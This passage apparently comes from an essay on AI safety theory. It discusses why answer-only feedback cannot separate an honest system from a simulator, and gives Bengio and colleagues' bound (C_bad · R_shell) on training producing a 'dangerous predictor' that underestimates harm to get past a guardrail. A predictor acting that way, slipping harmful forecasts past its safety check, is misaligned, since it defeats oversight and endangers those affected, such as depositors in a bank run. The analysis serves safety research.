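The theorem shows that a bad outcome is possible, but not how likely it is. This result depends largely on the third premise, since a method that might output any optimal system might obviously output a bad one. The substantive point is that feedback on answers alone cannot distinguish the honest system from the simulator, because both give the same answers in training.

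Developers could try to get around the theorem by using information about the system's internal workings, which Friedl and colleagues suggest researching. Training may also favour one of the two systems for reasons unrelated to feedback, such as simplicity. Rubi and Johannes made that argument for forecasters that report their plain estimate. But they doubt that training will by default produce an oracle that ignores all the effects of its predictions, including the indirect connections between similar systems, and they know of no way to make this more likely.

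The evaluator matters less for a forecaster scored on real events than for the code model. It is usually clear afterwards whether a bank suffered a run, so the evaluator may make few mistakes for the forecaster to copy. The ambiguity about readers' reactions remains, and the general lemma covers it.

### How rare dangerous predictors might be

Bengio and colleagues try to supply the missing probability for their own design, arguing that training is unlikely to produce a dangerous predictor, even before it has reached the honest posterior. Friedl and colleagues think their own theorem applies to this design too, but the two arguments are compatible, since a possible outcome can still be very improbable.

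A predictor counts as dangerous if, under the posterior, publishing the answers that pass the guardrail would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set limit, A_safe, compared with publishing nothing. The guardrail uses the predictor's own estimates of harm, so a dangerous predictor generally has to underestimate the harm its answers would do.

Bengio and colleagues bound the chance of getting one by first sorting all possible predictors into narrow bands by training loss.

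- **R_shell** is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band at initialisation, when the network's weights are still random.
- **C_bad** limits how far training can raise that share. At every training step, the share of dangerous predictors in each band is at most C_bad times what it was at initialisation.

The theorem states that, at any step,

Pr(training has produced a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad · R_shell

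This holds because, in every band, the initial dangerous share is at most R_shell and, by the definition of C_bad, training multiplies that share by at most C_bad. The dangerous share after training is therefore at most C_bad × R_shell in each band. The overall probability is an average of these shares, weighted by how likely the trained predictor is to fall in each band, so it has the same limit. For example, if at most one predictor in a million is initially dangerous in any band, and training raises that share at most a hundredfold, the probability is at most one in 10,000.

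The proof requires only that C_bad be finite and that training never reach predictors that had no chance of arising at initialisation. A finite C_bad can still be large enough to make the bound useless. The safety case therefore depends on the arguments that both quantities are small, and those arguments are much less certain than the theorem.

The case for a small R_shell is that serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. Suppose a harmful plan works only if the predictor underestimates the danger on 40 particular questions, and a random predictor in the band has a one-half chance of doing so on each question, independently of the others. Then only about one predictor in a trillion would make all 40 mistakes. Predictors with the same loss can be wrong in a huge number of other ways, most of which do not support any plan.

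The argument that C_bad is small assumes consequence-invariant training, in which no training signal depends on the effects of published answers. Such training can concentrate on dangerous predictors only if they happen to have more of something it does reward, such as accuracy or coherence.

The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the mistakes are independent. A network that had learned a goal could make all 40 mistakes through one mechanism, and such a mechanism might be far more common among networks than a count of possible answer patterns suggests. Bengio and colleagues reply that the resulting pattern of mistakes would still be rare, whatever its cause. They include correction terms for uneven initialisation and for what training might accidentally favour, and argue that these are small compared with the number of ways to be wrong. This is plausible but hard to check.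 Randomly initialised networks almost never have a low loss, so sampling them would not be enough to estimate R_shell for the most important bands.

Bengio and colleagues also assume that the posterior itself would be safe behind the guardrail. If the data contained no evidence of a hazard, the posterior could miss it, and a predictor that matched the posterior perfectly would too.

The argument also excludes harms that a single mistaken prediction is likely to cause. This matters for the newspaper, because one report can start a bank run. A report of 1 would get past the guardrail only if the predictor misjudged how depositors would respond to it, but two or three wrong estimates about the same bank might be enough. The case for rarity is much stronger for a plan that needs hundreds of coordinated forecasts than for one bad forecast about a fragile bank.
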